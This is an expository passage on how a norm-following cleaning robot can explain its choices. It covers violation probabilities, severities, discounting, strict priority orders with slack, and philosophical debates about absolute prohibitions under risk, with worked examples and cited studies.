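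A program that solves the equation this way should start every state at zero. In a state where the robot can wait safely forever, the equation reduces to P_i = P_i, so a starting guess of 0.3 would stay at 0.3. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, work with the opposite quantity, the probability of never violating a constraint. They note that its equation generally lacks the property that guarantees errors shrink at every pass in ordinary value calculations.

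A robot can also learn the probabilities from experience. In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) simulated a robot that had to cross several rooms to reach a table. Taking a wrong exit ended the attempt. Besides its Q-values, the robot stored the probability that each action would lead to success, and it updated both after every step. To update the probabilities, it replaced the reward with a flag that was 1 on success, and it did not discount. Storing the probabilities doubles the memory needed, but it lets the robot report that going left has a 73.6% chance of reaching the goal, which is easier for most people to understand than a Q-value of −0.181.

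The same method works for norms if v_i replaces the success flag and the update includes the factor (1 − v_i). The experiment didn't need this factor because each attempt ended at the first success or failure. A cleaning robot carries on after a violation, so without the factor its update would count later violations too. The update should also look ahead to the action the robot will take after training, as drQ does.

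Cruz and colleagues also tried a shortcut that estimates the chance of success from the logarithm of the Q-value, without a second table. They designed it for tasks with a reward at the end, where a lower Q-value mostly means the goal is further away. It does not suit norms. With an injury value of −5,000 and a penalty of 40,000, the formula gives about 55% instead of 12.5%, before its adjustment for random transitions.

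Another option is to run the policy many times and count the runs that contain a violation. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) describe a training method that estimates safety constraints from batches of runs, including limits on the chance of a collision. They used it to train a humanoid robot and a small drone. But counting works badly for rare events. If the chance of a violation is 1 in 40,000, a reliable estimate would take hundreds of thousands of runs.

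### Computing the severity

The mean severity given a violation is the undiscounted expected severity divided by the violation probability. For leaving the glass for one step, this is 5,000 / 0.125, or 40,000. The expected severity and the probability must be calculated for the same policy over the same period. If the violation probability is zero, there is no severity to report.

A small error in a small probability can greatly distort the reported mean severity. Suppose the true chance of injury is 0.001 and the expected severity is 40. If the robot estimates the chance as 0.002 but gets the expected severity right, it will report a mean severity of 20,000 (40 / 0.002), half the true figure.

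Kasenberg and Scheutz give every injury the same cost, so dividing to find the mean severity in the one-step case only returns the weight that the designers chose. The mean severity is more informative when the designers grade injuries, because it then shows whether an action risks mostly scratches or mostly deep cuts.

### Chances, counts and discounting

The violation probability is the chance of at least one violation, which differs from the expected number of violations. If the robot never vacuums, the human enters the room and gets hurt 0.86 times on average in ten steps, while the chance of at least one injury is 74%. Over 100 steps, the average rises to 6.5 injuries, but the chance can't exceed 100%.

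Mestres and colleagues point out that a limit on the chance of a violation differs from a limit on expected total cost. The expected number of violations is never smaller than the chance of at least one, so keeping the expected number below 0.05 also keeps the chance below 5%. But a low chance does not guarantee a low expected number. For example, a robot with a 5% chance of getting stuck in a situation where it breaks a norm 100 times has an expected number of 5 violations.

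Discounting distorts both figures. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation 100 steps away counts for only 37% of its full weight. In the longer glass case, the human has a 0.004 chance of stepping on the glass at each time step, so an injury is certain to happen eventually if the robot never vacuums. The component value for injury is then −16,000, and dividing its size by 40,000 gives 0.4, which is a discounted count of injuries. Adding the discount factor to the equation for P_i gives 0.29. Either number would be far too low as an estimate of the chance of an injury.

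Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) use the discounted version of the equation to train robots to avoid violations in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*. They note that a low value can mean either that a violation is unlikely or that it is far off. This ambiguity is a serious fault in an explanation, though it may be harmless in training, where an early warning is useful.

Li and colleagues show that a discounted probability is the true probability of an event if the episode has a fixed chance of ending after every step. In the glass case, 29% is the chance that the human gets hurt before the episode ends, if it has a 1% chance of ending after each step. Few people would guess that from the number. "A 33% chance of injury within the next 100 steps" describes the same policy and is much easier to understand. The robot can compute this probability by dropping the discount and stopping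 the calculation after 100 steps.

### Norms about sequences of events

The equation for P_i assumes that the robot can tell from a single step whether it has broken the norm, but some norms depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the robot must warn the human about any broken glass before it leaves the room. Leaving breaks this norm only if the robot has not yet given the warning, and the robot cannot tell that from its position alone.

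Kasenberg and Scheutz deal with this by adding the state of each norm's automaton to the state of the MDP. For the warning norm, the automaton could have three states: no warning owed, warning owed and norm broken. "In the doorway with a warning owed" and "in the doorway with no warning owed" then become separate states. The step that moves the automaton to "norm broken" has v_i = 1, and the calculation proceeds as before. The drawback is that ten such norms could multiply the number of states by 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

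Norms that limit a total need a similar addition to the state. If the robot may make only a limited amount of noise each night, the state must include how much of that budget remains. Lu and Yi (2026) compute the chance of exceeding such a budget this way in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*. To keep the number of states finite, they round the starting budget down and each deduction up, so the result errs towards overstating the risk.

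When Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner suspends a norm, the norm's automaton stays in the same state and may never record the violation, so v_i has to be 1 whenever the planner suspends norm i. After each step, the planner also reconsiders which norms to treat as suspended in the past, given what has happened since. The robot could therefore name different violations when asked to explain the same action at different times, unless it keeps a record of its original reasons.

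For some norms, no single step counts as the violation. With "eventually clean the room", for example, the robot could always clean the room later. The violation probability for such a norm is 1 minus the probability that the robot ever satisfies it. A deadline, such as "clean the room within 20 steps", makes the violation easier to identify and explain.

### The glass case by action and norm

The table below shows the results of these calculations for a version where the glass stays until the robot vacuums it and the human has a 0.125 chance of entering at each step. It ignores other messes. Each cell gives the chance of breaking the norm at least once, followed by the mean total severity if that happens.

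| What the robot does | Keep the rooms clean | Avoid damage to the robot | Do not let humans come to injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuums now | 0% | 100%, severity 200 | 0% |
| Leaves the glass for one step, then vacuums | 100%, severity 1 | 100%, severity 200 | 12.5%, severity 40,000 |
| Never vacuums (first 5 steps) | 100%, severity 5 | 0% | 49%, severity about 41,300 |
| Never vacuums (first 10 steps) | 100%, severity 10 | 0% | 74%, severity about 46,700 |

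The severity of injury rises above 40,000 in the last two rows because the human may get hurt more than once. Leaving the glass for one step does not reduce the damage to the robot, since it still has to vacuum afterwards. The robot avoids damage only if it never vacuums, but the risk to the human then grows rapidly.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, divide explanations that compare alternatives into those that contrast outcomes and those that contrast objectives, and place reward decomposition in the second group. A table of chances and severities belongs partly to both groups, because the chances describe what may happen and the severities how much it matters to the robot's objectives.

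*Explaining probabilistic trade-offs between norm violations with reward decomposition* cites *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) as an example of contrasting outcomes. In the 2018 method, classifiers translate states and actions into terms that people understand, such as being next to a monster or falling into a trap, and label each outcome good or bad. The program then simulates the robot's policy and the foil, which is the alternative it is compared with, and reports the consequences that occur under only one of them.

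This shows people what an action may lead to, which a component value does not. However, the method normally simulates only the most probable path, which in the glass case contains no injury. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that a model of all possible paths could replace the single path.

They also showed 82 people pairs of sample explanations and asked which ones helped most. Participants tended to prefer detailed explanations that covered the robot's whole strategy instead of one action. The example was so simple that the best next action was usually obvious, which may have made explanations of single actions seem pointless. The survey didn't measure whether people understood the robot better.

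### The switching probability

The table would be more useful if it also showed the switching probability, the level of risk at which the robot's choice would change. When someone else removes the glass after one step, this probability is 199/40,000, or about 0.5%, far below the estimated risk of 12.5%.

The switching probability is far lower if nobody else will remove the glass. If the foil is to vacuum one step later, its penalty is 1 for the dirty room, 40,000*p* for the risk of injury and 198 for the delayed damage. The total, 199 + 40,000*p*, equals 200 when *p* is 1 in 40,000. If the foil is never to vacuum, the penalty is (1 + 40,000*p*)/(1 − 0.99), which equals 200 at the same value of *p*.

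The assumption about who removes the glass can therefore change the decision. When *p* is 0.004, for example, the robot should vacuum at once if nobody else will remove the glass, but should leave the glass if someone else is about to remove it. A resident who asks "Why didn't you just leave it?" may be planning to sweep up the glass themselves. The robot's explanation will make no sense to them unless it includes the assumption that nobody else would remove the glass.

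The figure of 1 in 40,000 also depends on discounting. Waiting one step reduces the penalty for damage from 200 to 198 only because later penalties count for less, and the penalty for the dirty room cancels half of that gain. With a discount factor above 0.995, waiting would never be worthwhile, even if nobody could get hurt. A robot should therefore not imply that 1 in 40,000 depends only on the weights for injury and damage.

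This affects how the robot should choose a foil. The value of leaving the glass assumes that the robot returns to its usual policy after one step, so an RDX based on it compares vacuuming now with vacuuming one step later. With *p* at 0.125, the differences are +1 for clean rooms, −2 for damage and +5,000 for injury. The damage difference is small because the damage occurs either way. Someone who wanted the robot to leave the glass alone permanently would expect the comparison to show the full 200 for damage.

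A foil therefore has to specify what the robot does later as well as what it does first. Van der Waa and colleagues build such a foil from a person's question. They add a bonus to the values of the actions the person suggests, and the bonus fades as the robot moves away from its current state. The resulting policy follows the suggestion for a while and then returns to the robot's original policy. Designers can set how far the bonus extends, so the method could produce a short delay or a policy of leaving the glass for much longer.

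If the robot doesn't know which foil the person has in mind, it could show the one that comes closest to beating its choice. With *p* at 0.125, that is vacuuming one step later, which incurs a penalty of 5,199, while never vacuuming incurs one of hundreds of thousands. Showing only the second foil would make the decision look easier than it was. The robot could add that its choice beats both foils as long as the risk is at least 1 in 40,000.

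### Violations that happen together

Like component values, separate chances do not show whether violations would happen together. In the earlier example, if a resident steps on the glass, the robot breaks both the norm protecting humans and the norm protecting household members. The chance of breaking each norm is 12.5%, and so is the chance of breaking both. Someone who saw two separate bars might assume the violations were independent and conclude that the chance of at least one was 23% and the chance of both was less than 2%.

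The equation for P_i can also be used to find the missing figure, the chance of breaking both norms. If v is 1 whenever a step breaks either norm, the equation gives the chance of breaking at least one. Subtracting this from the sum of the two separate chances gives the chance of breaking both. For the resident, this is 12.5% + 12.5% − 12.5%, or 12.5%. The robot must repeat the calculation for each pair of norms, and twenty norms form 190 pairs, so it would probably have to show only the pairs that matter most.

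### The spread of outcomes

A mean severity can also hide very different outcomes. Suppose nine injuries in ten are scratches with a severity of 4,000, and the tenth is a severed artery with a severity of 364,000. The mean is 40,000, which is far from the severity of either injury. People may care much more about the 1.25% chance of a severed artery than about the 11.25% chance of a scratch.

*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* describes a program that learns a probability distribution over the possible totals for each part of the reward. For a norm, this would show how likely each total severity is, instead of only the average. However, the program finds the parts itself, so they may not correspond to recognisable norms.

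The program also treats the parts as independent when combining them, although its designers say they usually are not. In their tests on Atari games, assuming independence performed much better than modelling how the parts depend on each other, which they attribute to having more data for each estimate. The assumption is reasonable when the aim is a high score, but in an explanation it would produce the same false 23% for the resident and the glass.

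Variance, a common measure of how widely outcomes vary, can't replace the distribution or the violation probability. Geibel and Wysotzki found in a simple grid world that heading for dangerous states as fast as possible produced no more variance than heading for the goal as fast as possible. A robot that is certain to hurt someone has very predictable results. (Tail averages, which cover only the worst outcomes, belong with risk-averse robots, since those robots use them to choose their actions.)

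### When violations happen

If the robot never vacuums, the chance that the first injury happens at a given step starts at 12.5%, then falls to 10.9%, 9.6%, 8.4% and 7.3%. A resident who plans to sweep up the glass in five steps' time therefore accepts a 49% risk of an injury before then. People can use these step-by-step chances to judge how soon they need to act, which they can't do from the 74% chance of an injury within ten steps alone.

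*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) splits values by time as well as by reward component. For each future step, the method predicts either the expected reward for each component or the probability of a chosen event. In an earlier paper, *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) trained programs to predict their next several rewards separately.

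Ruggeri and colleagues tested their method on a simulated taxi that had to collect and deliver a passenger before its fuel ran out. One move in ten failed because of traffic but still used fuel. With ten units of fuel, the taxi would most likely pick up the passenger at steps 4 to 5 and drop them off at steps 9 to 10. With nine units, it would probably refuel first and deliver the passenger more than ten steps later. The predictions showed this change of plan, along with the chance that early traffic would force a detour to the gas station even with ten units.

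The method can also compare two actions by subtracting one's predictions from the other's, as *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) does with learned expectations about future states. In one situation, the taxi's best first move was south, which led to a quick delivery but carried about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Moving east led the taxi to refuel first, but the route was longer and the risk of running out was similar. The timeline showed that the taxi preferred south because it was faster rather than safer.

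These predictions need careful labels when they are about norms, because each one gives the chance that a violation happens at a particular step, whether or not it has happened before. Their sum is the expected number of violations, which can be higher than the chance of at least one. The two are equal for running out of fuel, because that ends the taxi's trip. For the glass, the sum over ten steps is 0.86, while the chance of at least one injury is 0.74. A timeline that shows the chance of a first violation at each step avoids this problem.

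### Errors in the probabilities

Learned probabilities can be wrong, and errors for the rejected action matter as much as errors for the chosen one. Ruggeri and colleagues compared their predictions with exact values and concluded that the explanations were reliable because the average squared error was below 0.001 for every event. But the largest errors were much bigger. Over ten training runs, the largest error in the probability of running out of fuel averaged 0.17 for actions the taxi chose and 0.34 for actions it rejected. A robot that made such an error about the glass could report a safe action as dangerous or a dangerous one as safe. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest adding confidence intervals in future work.

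Even an exact calculation can be wrong if its inputs are estimates. Lu and Yi address this with a pessimistic version of the equation for violation probability. The program collects samples of what follows each action and works out a range of probabilities that fit them. At every step of the calculation, it uses whichever probabilities in the range make a violation most likely. If the true probabilities lie within the range, the result can't be lower than the true risk.

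In the glass example, suppose the robot has watched the human for 80 steps and seen them enter ten times. Its best estimate of the probability of entry is 12.5%, and their formula gives a 95% confidence range of about 3% to 31%, if this is the only probability the robot has to estimate. The whole range lies above 0.5%, the switching probability for the one-step case, so the robot can admit to considerable uncertainty and still say that it would have vacuumed at any probability in that range.

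Suppose the robot has watched for 100 steps and never seen the human enter. Its best estimate of the chance of entry is zero, but the range extends to about 7%, above the 0.5% at which it should start to vacuum. If the glass stayed for ten steps, the top of the range would imply a 53% risk of injury. The robot would have to watch for more than 2,000 steps without an entry before the top of the range fell below 0.5%. Its choice therefore depends on how cautiously it treats missing evidence, and an explanation that cited only "a 0% chance of injury" would leave that out.

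Li and colleagues show that the risk in the same physical situation can depend on the robot's beliefs about its environment. Suppose the robot thinks the human is equally likely to be restless, with a 20% chance of entering at each step, or settled, with a 5% chance. The average is still 12.5%, but the chance of an injury over ten steps is 65% instead of 74%, because a settled human may well stay away the whole time.

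The robot also updates its estimate as it watches. After five steps without an entry, the human is more likely to be the settled kind, and the chance of an entry at the next step falls to about 9.5%. If someone later asks why the robot vacuumed at the start, it should cite the 12.5% it relied on then, not the later estimate.

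## How can a choice made by strict priority be explained?

If norms are weighted, enough gains on minor norms can make up for breaking a major one, which people may not accept. Designers can rule this out with a priority (lexicographic) order, in which no gain on a lower norm makes up for a loss on a higher one. The robot compares its options on the highest norm and considers the next norm only if they tie, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. An explanation that adds up gains and losses across all the norms would misdescribe such a choice.

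### The shopping robot

*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that goes shopping for someone who wants glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one of them, but it could also walk out with an item without paying. One rule forbids it to leave the store with anything it has not bought. Another requires it to leave with everything. The robot buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

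Each rule has a weight and a priority. Rules with the same priority trade off by weight, as in Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, while rules with different priorities do not trade off. The violation cost of a rule is the number of objects for which the robot breaks it, so stealing two items has twice the violation cost of stealing one. The rule against stealing has the higher priority. Leaving without the watch breaks only the lower-priority rule, so the robot prefers it to any theft.

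A user can ask the robot why something was true of its behaviour. The program handles the question in three steps:

1. It checks the premise. If the user asks why the robot didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses.
2. It checks whether things could have gone otherwise. If the user asks why the robot didn't buy everything, it replies that this was impossible.
3. If there was an alternative, it plans the best one and compares the violations.

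*Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) gives the algorithm for the last step. Suppose the user asks why the robot did not leave with everything. The program adds "leave with everything" as a temporary norm above all the others and plans again. The new plan must satisfy the temporary norm and otherwise break the robot's real rules as little as possible. Here, the robot would buy the watch and steal the glasses. Since this is the best plan for leaving with everything, showing that it is worse than what the robot did shows that every other such plan is worse too.

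The robot answers that it could have left with everything, but that this would have broken more important rules. The user can then ask how it would have done so, which rules it would have broken and why that would have been worse. To the last question, the robot replies that leaving with glasses it had not bought is worse than leaving without the watch. If the user asks why it bought the glasses, the robot says that it could have bought the watch instead without breaking more important rules.

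The answer "It was impossible" is less helpful because it does not mention the lack of money. Kasenberg and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that the program does not look for the cause. The phrase "more important rules" can be false, because the program uses it whenever the alternative is worse. Suppose three rules share one priority level, and the robot can afford either a watch (weight 3) or both glasses and a card (weight 2 each). It buys the glasses and the card. Buying the watch would have broken two less important rules, but the robot would call them more important.

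The system in a companion paper, *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), lets users add norms, remove them, or ask what the robot would do without one, which directly shows which norm decided a choice. However, the system places every new norm above the existing ones. If a resident told a cleaning robot with this system to make no noise in the evening, they would unknowingly rank quiet above preventing injury, and the robot would leave broken glass on the floor overnight. The paper suggests that a future version could show users what the robot would do with the new norm at different priorities and ask which they prefer.

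### How people rated the answers

Kasenberg and colleagues tested the explanations on 89 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants read five written dialogues with the robot, in one of three versions. The full version contained the answers and follow-up questions described above. In the brief version, which was written by hand, the robot said little more than that the alternative would have broken more important rules. The raw version had the same content as the full one, but with the logical formulas left almost untranslated in the sentences.

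After each dialogue, participants rated three statements on a five-point scale: that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, that they understood how it makes decisions, and that they trusted its ability to obey norms in a principled way.

| Rating | Effect of version | Variation explained by version | Full against brief | Full against raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the message | F(2,86) = 14.26, p < 0.001 | 25% | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
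| Understood how it decides | F(2,86) = 16.82, p < 0.001 | 28% | Higher (p = 0.001) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Trusted it to obey norms | F(2,86) = 5.70, p = 0.005 | 12% | No significant difference (p = 0.060) | Higher (p = 0.004) |

The paper concludes that the full version did better on trust than both the brief and raw versions, but its figures support this only for the comparison with the raw version. The brief and raw versions did not differ significantly on any rating.

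These ratings measure whether people felt they understood the robot. Participants were not asked to predict what it would do next. The full version included follow-up questions and the brief one did not, so some of its advantage may come from length. The 2020 paper warns against reading the study as evidence for the explanation algorithm, since all three versions used the same one. The study does suggest that people prefer to hear in plain English which rules were at stake.

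Every action in the shop has one certain result, so the robot can compare what it did with a single alternative course of events. Kasenberg and colleagues leave open how a robot should explain a bad outcome that came about by chance, and the 2020 paper still calls it unclear what to say after "bad luck". The planner can handle probabilities, but the explanation program can't, because when chance is involved an alternative action could lead to many different courses of events.

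### The first level that differs

A minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which weighs advantages against disadvantages, does not suit a priority order, because weights on different levels have no common scale. In the shop, designers could give a theft a weight of 1 and a missing item a weight of 5 without changing what the robot does. The robot's choice not to steal then has an advantage of 1 and a disadvantage of 5, so no MSX exists, although the choice is correct. With the weights swapped, an MSX exists, but it wrongly suggests that six missing items would justify a theft, when the robot would not steal even to obtain a thousand.

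What justifies the choice is the highest level at which the two options differ, and the 2020 paper defines the robot's preferences in exactly this way. A program can find that level as follows:

1. For each priority level, add up the weighted component values of the norms on that level.
2. Compare the totals for the chosen action and the foil, starting at the top.
3. Stop at the first level where they differ, and report the difference.

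If several norms share the deciding level, an MSX for that level alone can show which of them mattered. The explanation should also mention any ties at higher levels. In the example of the puddle that evaporates harmlessly, suppose the robot ranks injury first, damage second and cleanliness third. Waiting and vacuuming tie on injury, so damage decides. Mentioning the tie shows a resident who suspects that the robot prioritized its own protection over their safety that both options were equally safe for them.

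Strict priority allows shorter explanations than weights do. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) explains a nurse-scheduling program's choice by listing the policies an alternative schedule would break. Leaving a shift one nurse short carries a penalty of 6, and ignoring a nurse's preference carries 3, so two ignored preferences count as much as one missing nurse. If the original schedule also broke some policies, a list of the alternative's violations would not show which schedule was better. In a survey of 12 people, nine said each of two sample explanations made sense on first reading, but five wanted more information about one of them.

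### What chance does to a strict order

When outcomes are certain, weights can imitate a priority order. The 2020 paper notes that a higher norm only needs a weight greater than the sum of all the lower ones. Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights meet this condition, since 40,000 for injury is more than 200 for damage plus 1 for a dirty room. If every outcome were certain and the robot could break each norm only once, their planner would make the same choices as a strict priority order.

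Weighted penalties and a strict priority order can lead to different choices when outcomes are uncertain. In the one-step glass case with a 0.001 chance of injury, leaving the glass has an expected penalty of 41, against 200 for vacuuming, so the weights favour leaving it. A priority order with injury at the top favours vacuuming, because vacuuming carries no chance of injury. It favours vacuuming at any chance of injury above zero, even one in a billion, so the switching probability is zero.

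The explanation that vacuuming had the lower chance of injury is short and true, but the same explanation will fit nearly everything the robot does. Exact ties are common in the shop, but two probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so the norms about damage and cleanliness hardly ever affect the choice. Suppose someone might trip over the robot while it vacuums, so that vacuuming carries a 0.10001% chance of injury and leaving the glass carries 0.1%. The robot leaves the glass because of a difference of one in ten million, which it could never detect by watching people walk around a house.

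The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this approach "implausibly fanatical" because it minimises the chance of a violation no matter what must be given up. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, also find a strict order too rigid, because it does not allow a minimal risk in return for a large saving.

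### Slack

Their remedy is slack, a loss on a higher norm that the planner ignores so that lower norms can count. The planner goes through the norms from the top. At each one, it finds the best remaining action and discards every action that falls short of it by more than the slack:

A_{i+1}(s) = { a in A_i(s) : max Q_i(s, a′) − Q_i(s, a) ≤ η_i }

Here A_i(s) is the set of actions still available when the planner reaches norm i, η_i is the slack for that norm, and the maximum is over all a′ in A_i(s). Suppose the slack on injury is 0.5 percentage points. When the chance of injury from leaving the glass is 0.1%, both actions remain available after the first round, and the robot leaves the glass to avoid damage. When the chance is 12.5%, only vacuuming remains available.

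Slack and weights lead to almost the same switching probability in this example only by coincidence. Slack ignores how much the robot gains on the lower norms. If an action adds 0.4 points to the chance of injury and saves only a penalty of 1 for a dirty floor, a robot with this slack takes it. With Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights, it would refuse, because the added risk counts for 160. A priority order with slack can therefore protect people less than weights do, and describing it as "injury comes first" would hide this.

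*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) uses the same rule for robots that learn from experience, and calls the slack a tolerance. The paper proves that its method reaches the best policy under a strict order if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' values. Designers generally cannot know that limit in advance. The tolerance here has a different purpose, to stop small learning errors from breaking ties. An explanation should make clear which purpose applied, because being unable to tell two risks apart is different from accepting the higher one.

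Slack also differs from a fixed cap on risk because it is measured from the safest available action. If every action carries at least a 3% chance of injury, a cap of 0.5% rules them all out, while slack of 0.5 percentage points still allows the safest one. Skalse and colleagues count this as a strength because designers don't need to know how safe the robot can be. But a robot that cites its slack tells people only that its choice was nearly as safe as the safest option, which may itself have been dangerous.

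The order of the norms can also change with the situation. Wray and colleagues plan routes for a car that can drive itself on some roads. When the driver is alert, travel time comes first, with ten seconds of slack to favour roads where the car can drive itself. When the driver is tired, the first priority is to limit how much they have to drive. Wray and colleagues prove that a varying order can lead to policies that no single set of weights would produce. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) also studies orders that depend on context. A robot whose order of norms changes has to explain which order it used, and why, before its comparison of norms will make sense.

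### Three options and a circle

Slack can make an explanation that compares only two options go wrong. Suppose the robot can vacuum the glass, cover it with a mat or put a warning light beside it, and that the slack on injury is again 0.5 points:

| Option | Chance of injury | Cost on lower norms |
|---|---|---|
| A: vacuum | 0% | 3 |
| B: cover with a mat | 0.4% | 2 |
| C: warning light | 0.8% | 1 |

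Comparing the options in pairs doesn't give the robot a best choice, because each option loses to another. B beats A because the difference of 0.4 points is within the slack and B costs less. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because the difference of 0.8 points is more than the slack and A is safer.

The psychologist Amos Tversky described this pattern in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). In one experiment, some participants preferred the larger prize when two gambles had nearly the same chance of winning, but preferred the better chance when the difference was large. Over a series of gambles, they preferred each gamble to the next, but the last to the first.

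Wray et al. and Skalse et al. avoid the circle by measuring slack from the best remaining option instead of comparing options in pairs. A is the safest option, at 0% risk. Only B is within 0.5 percentage points of A, so the planner discards C. B costs less than A, so the robot chooses B and covers the glass with a mat.

The explanation must follow the same steps as the choice. If a resident asks why the robot didn't use the warning light (C), comparing B with C shows a difference of 0.4 points in the chance of injury. This looks inconsistent as a reason, because the robot ignored a difference of the same size when it preferred B to A. The correct answer is that the warning light was 0.8 points riskier than vacuuming (A), the safest option.

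Option A affects the robot's choice even though the robot did not choose it. If the vacuum is broken, B is the safest remaining option, which puts C within the slack, and the robot switches from the mat to the warning light. A resident who sees this would be right to find it odd that losing the safest option made the robot accept more risk than necessary.

If the resident asks instead why the robot did not vacuum, the answer is that vacuuming was safer, but the difference was within the slack, so the robot chose based on the lower norms. The explanation should include the extra 0.4 points of risk, because that is the only thing the resident is likely to mind.

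### Slack that adds up

A small slack at each step can allow a large risk overall. In the longer glass case with a 0.004 chance of injury per step, suppose the robot ranks injury first, damage second and cleanliness third, with a slack on injury of 0.5 points per step. Leaving the glass for one more step adds 0.4 points, which is within the slack, so the robot leaves it to avoid damage. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the robot never vacuums, and the chance of an injury within 100 steps is 33%. Yet at each step, the robot can truthfully report that waiting one more step adds only 0.4 points.

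To prevent this, Wray and colleagues derive the slack per step from a limit on the total discounted loss. If the loss on a norm must not exceed δ, the slack at each step should be (1 − γ)δ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.5 points, the robot may ignore only 0.005 points per step, or one chance in 20,000, and it then vacuums at once. Skalse and colleagues prove a matching bound for learned policies. In the long run, the loss on the top norm is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, which here is a hundred times the tolerance.

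Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, point out that this precaution of dividing the slack among states can exclude good policies and leave the robot arbitrarily far from the best one. They apply the slack to the expected total from the starting state instead, although the best policy may then have to choose some actions at random. Because no single action is then within or beyond the slack, the robot can only explain how much of the total slack its whole policy uses.

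### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem with absolute prohibitions, which are norms that no good consequences can override. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three answers to the question of what such a prohibition implies for an act that only might break it.

Zero tolerance forbids any act with some chance of breaking the norm. Almost every act has some chance of killing an innocent person, so this would rule out even driving a friend to the airport, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Maximal tolerance forbids only acts that are certain to break the norm, so it would almost never apply, because hardly anything is certain. The remaining option is a threshold, which forbids an act if its chance of breaking the norm is above some level, such as 0.5%.

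Most of the prohibitions in this debate concern what people do, while the cleaning robot's injury norm also covers harm the robot allows. Huemer's argument applies to both kinds of norm because it covers any view on which some reasons outweigh any amount of others.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) contains the best-known objection to thresholds. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier. The moral theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers others unknowingly. Suppose each skier has the same chance *p* of being innocent, just below the threshold. Shooting either one is then permissible. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 2*p* − *p*², which is above the threshold, so shooting both is forbidden.

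One could reply that each shot should be judged separately. In response, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a marksman who can kill both skiers with one bullet. It is hard to believe that using one bullet is wrong if using two would be permissible.

A cleaning robot could face the same problem. Suppose there is broken glass in two rooms, each pile has a 0.4% chance of injuring a different resident, and the threshold is 0.5%. If the robot decides room by room, it is allowed to leave both piles. If a single command to skip tonight's cleaning covers both rooms, the chance of an injury is about 0.8% and the robot must refuse the command. Its explanation would depend on how its designers happened to divide its behaviour into actions.

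Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend thresholds by basing the prohibition on what each individual may object to. No resident faces more than a 0.4% risk, so on this view none has grounds to object, and the robot may leave both piles whether there is one command or two.

This settles the case of the two rooms, but Huemer raises two further difficulties. First, the problem returns when the same person faces several risks. If a resident faces a 0.4% risk of injury every night, the chance of at least one injury within a year is 77%. Second, following the rule can lead to many victims rather than one. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by destroying one of ten cities chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. With a threshold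 of 10% per person, the rule forbids shooting the man but permits destroying a city.

Another option is to apply the threshold to the total risk from a series of acts. Huemer objects that what is permissible now would then depend on the past. A jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need stronger proof in its next trial than a new jury would. Similarly, a robot might leave glass on Monday and vacuum an identical pile on Friday because it had used up its risk allowance by then. This seems less strange for a robot than for a jury, since designers can announce the allowance in advance and the robot can record how much it has used.

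Some philosophers would keep the strict order but ignore very small probabilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities seriously impairs rational decision-making. One problem is that what gets ignored depends on how the possibilities are divided. A robot that ignores chances below 0.5% would ignore a 0.4% chance of a cut to the left foot and a 0.4% chance of a cut to the right foot, but not a 0.8% chance of a cut to either foot.

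Huemer prefers to give up infinite weight. If a violation that is sure to happen has a finite weight W, a chance *p* of it counts for *p* × W, which is how Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner treats injuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise that caps the total weight of the lower-priority considerations. For example, if saving lives can never count for more than 100 and killing an innocent person counts for −1,000, no number of lives saved could justify a killing that is sure to happen, but a large enough number could justify up to a 10% risk of killing someone innocent.

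Discounting already gives Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights this property. Even if the robot took damage and left the rooms dirty at every step forever, the total penalty would be 201/(1 − 0.99), or 20,100. That is about half the penalty for one immediate injury, so the robot would never accept a certain injury now to avoid later damage, however great, though it would still accept a small risk of injury. The compromise also has a drawback. When losses are close to the limit, further losses hardly count, which can make the robot reckless.

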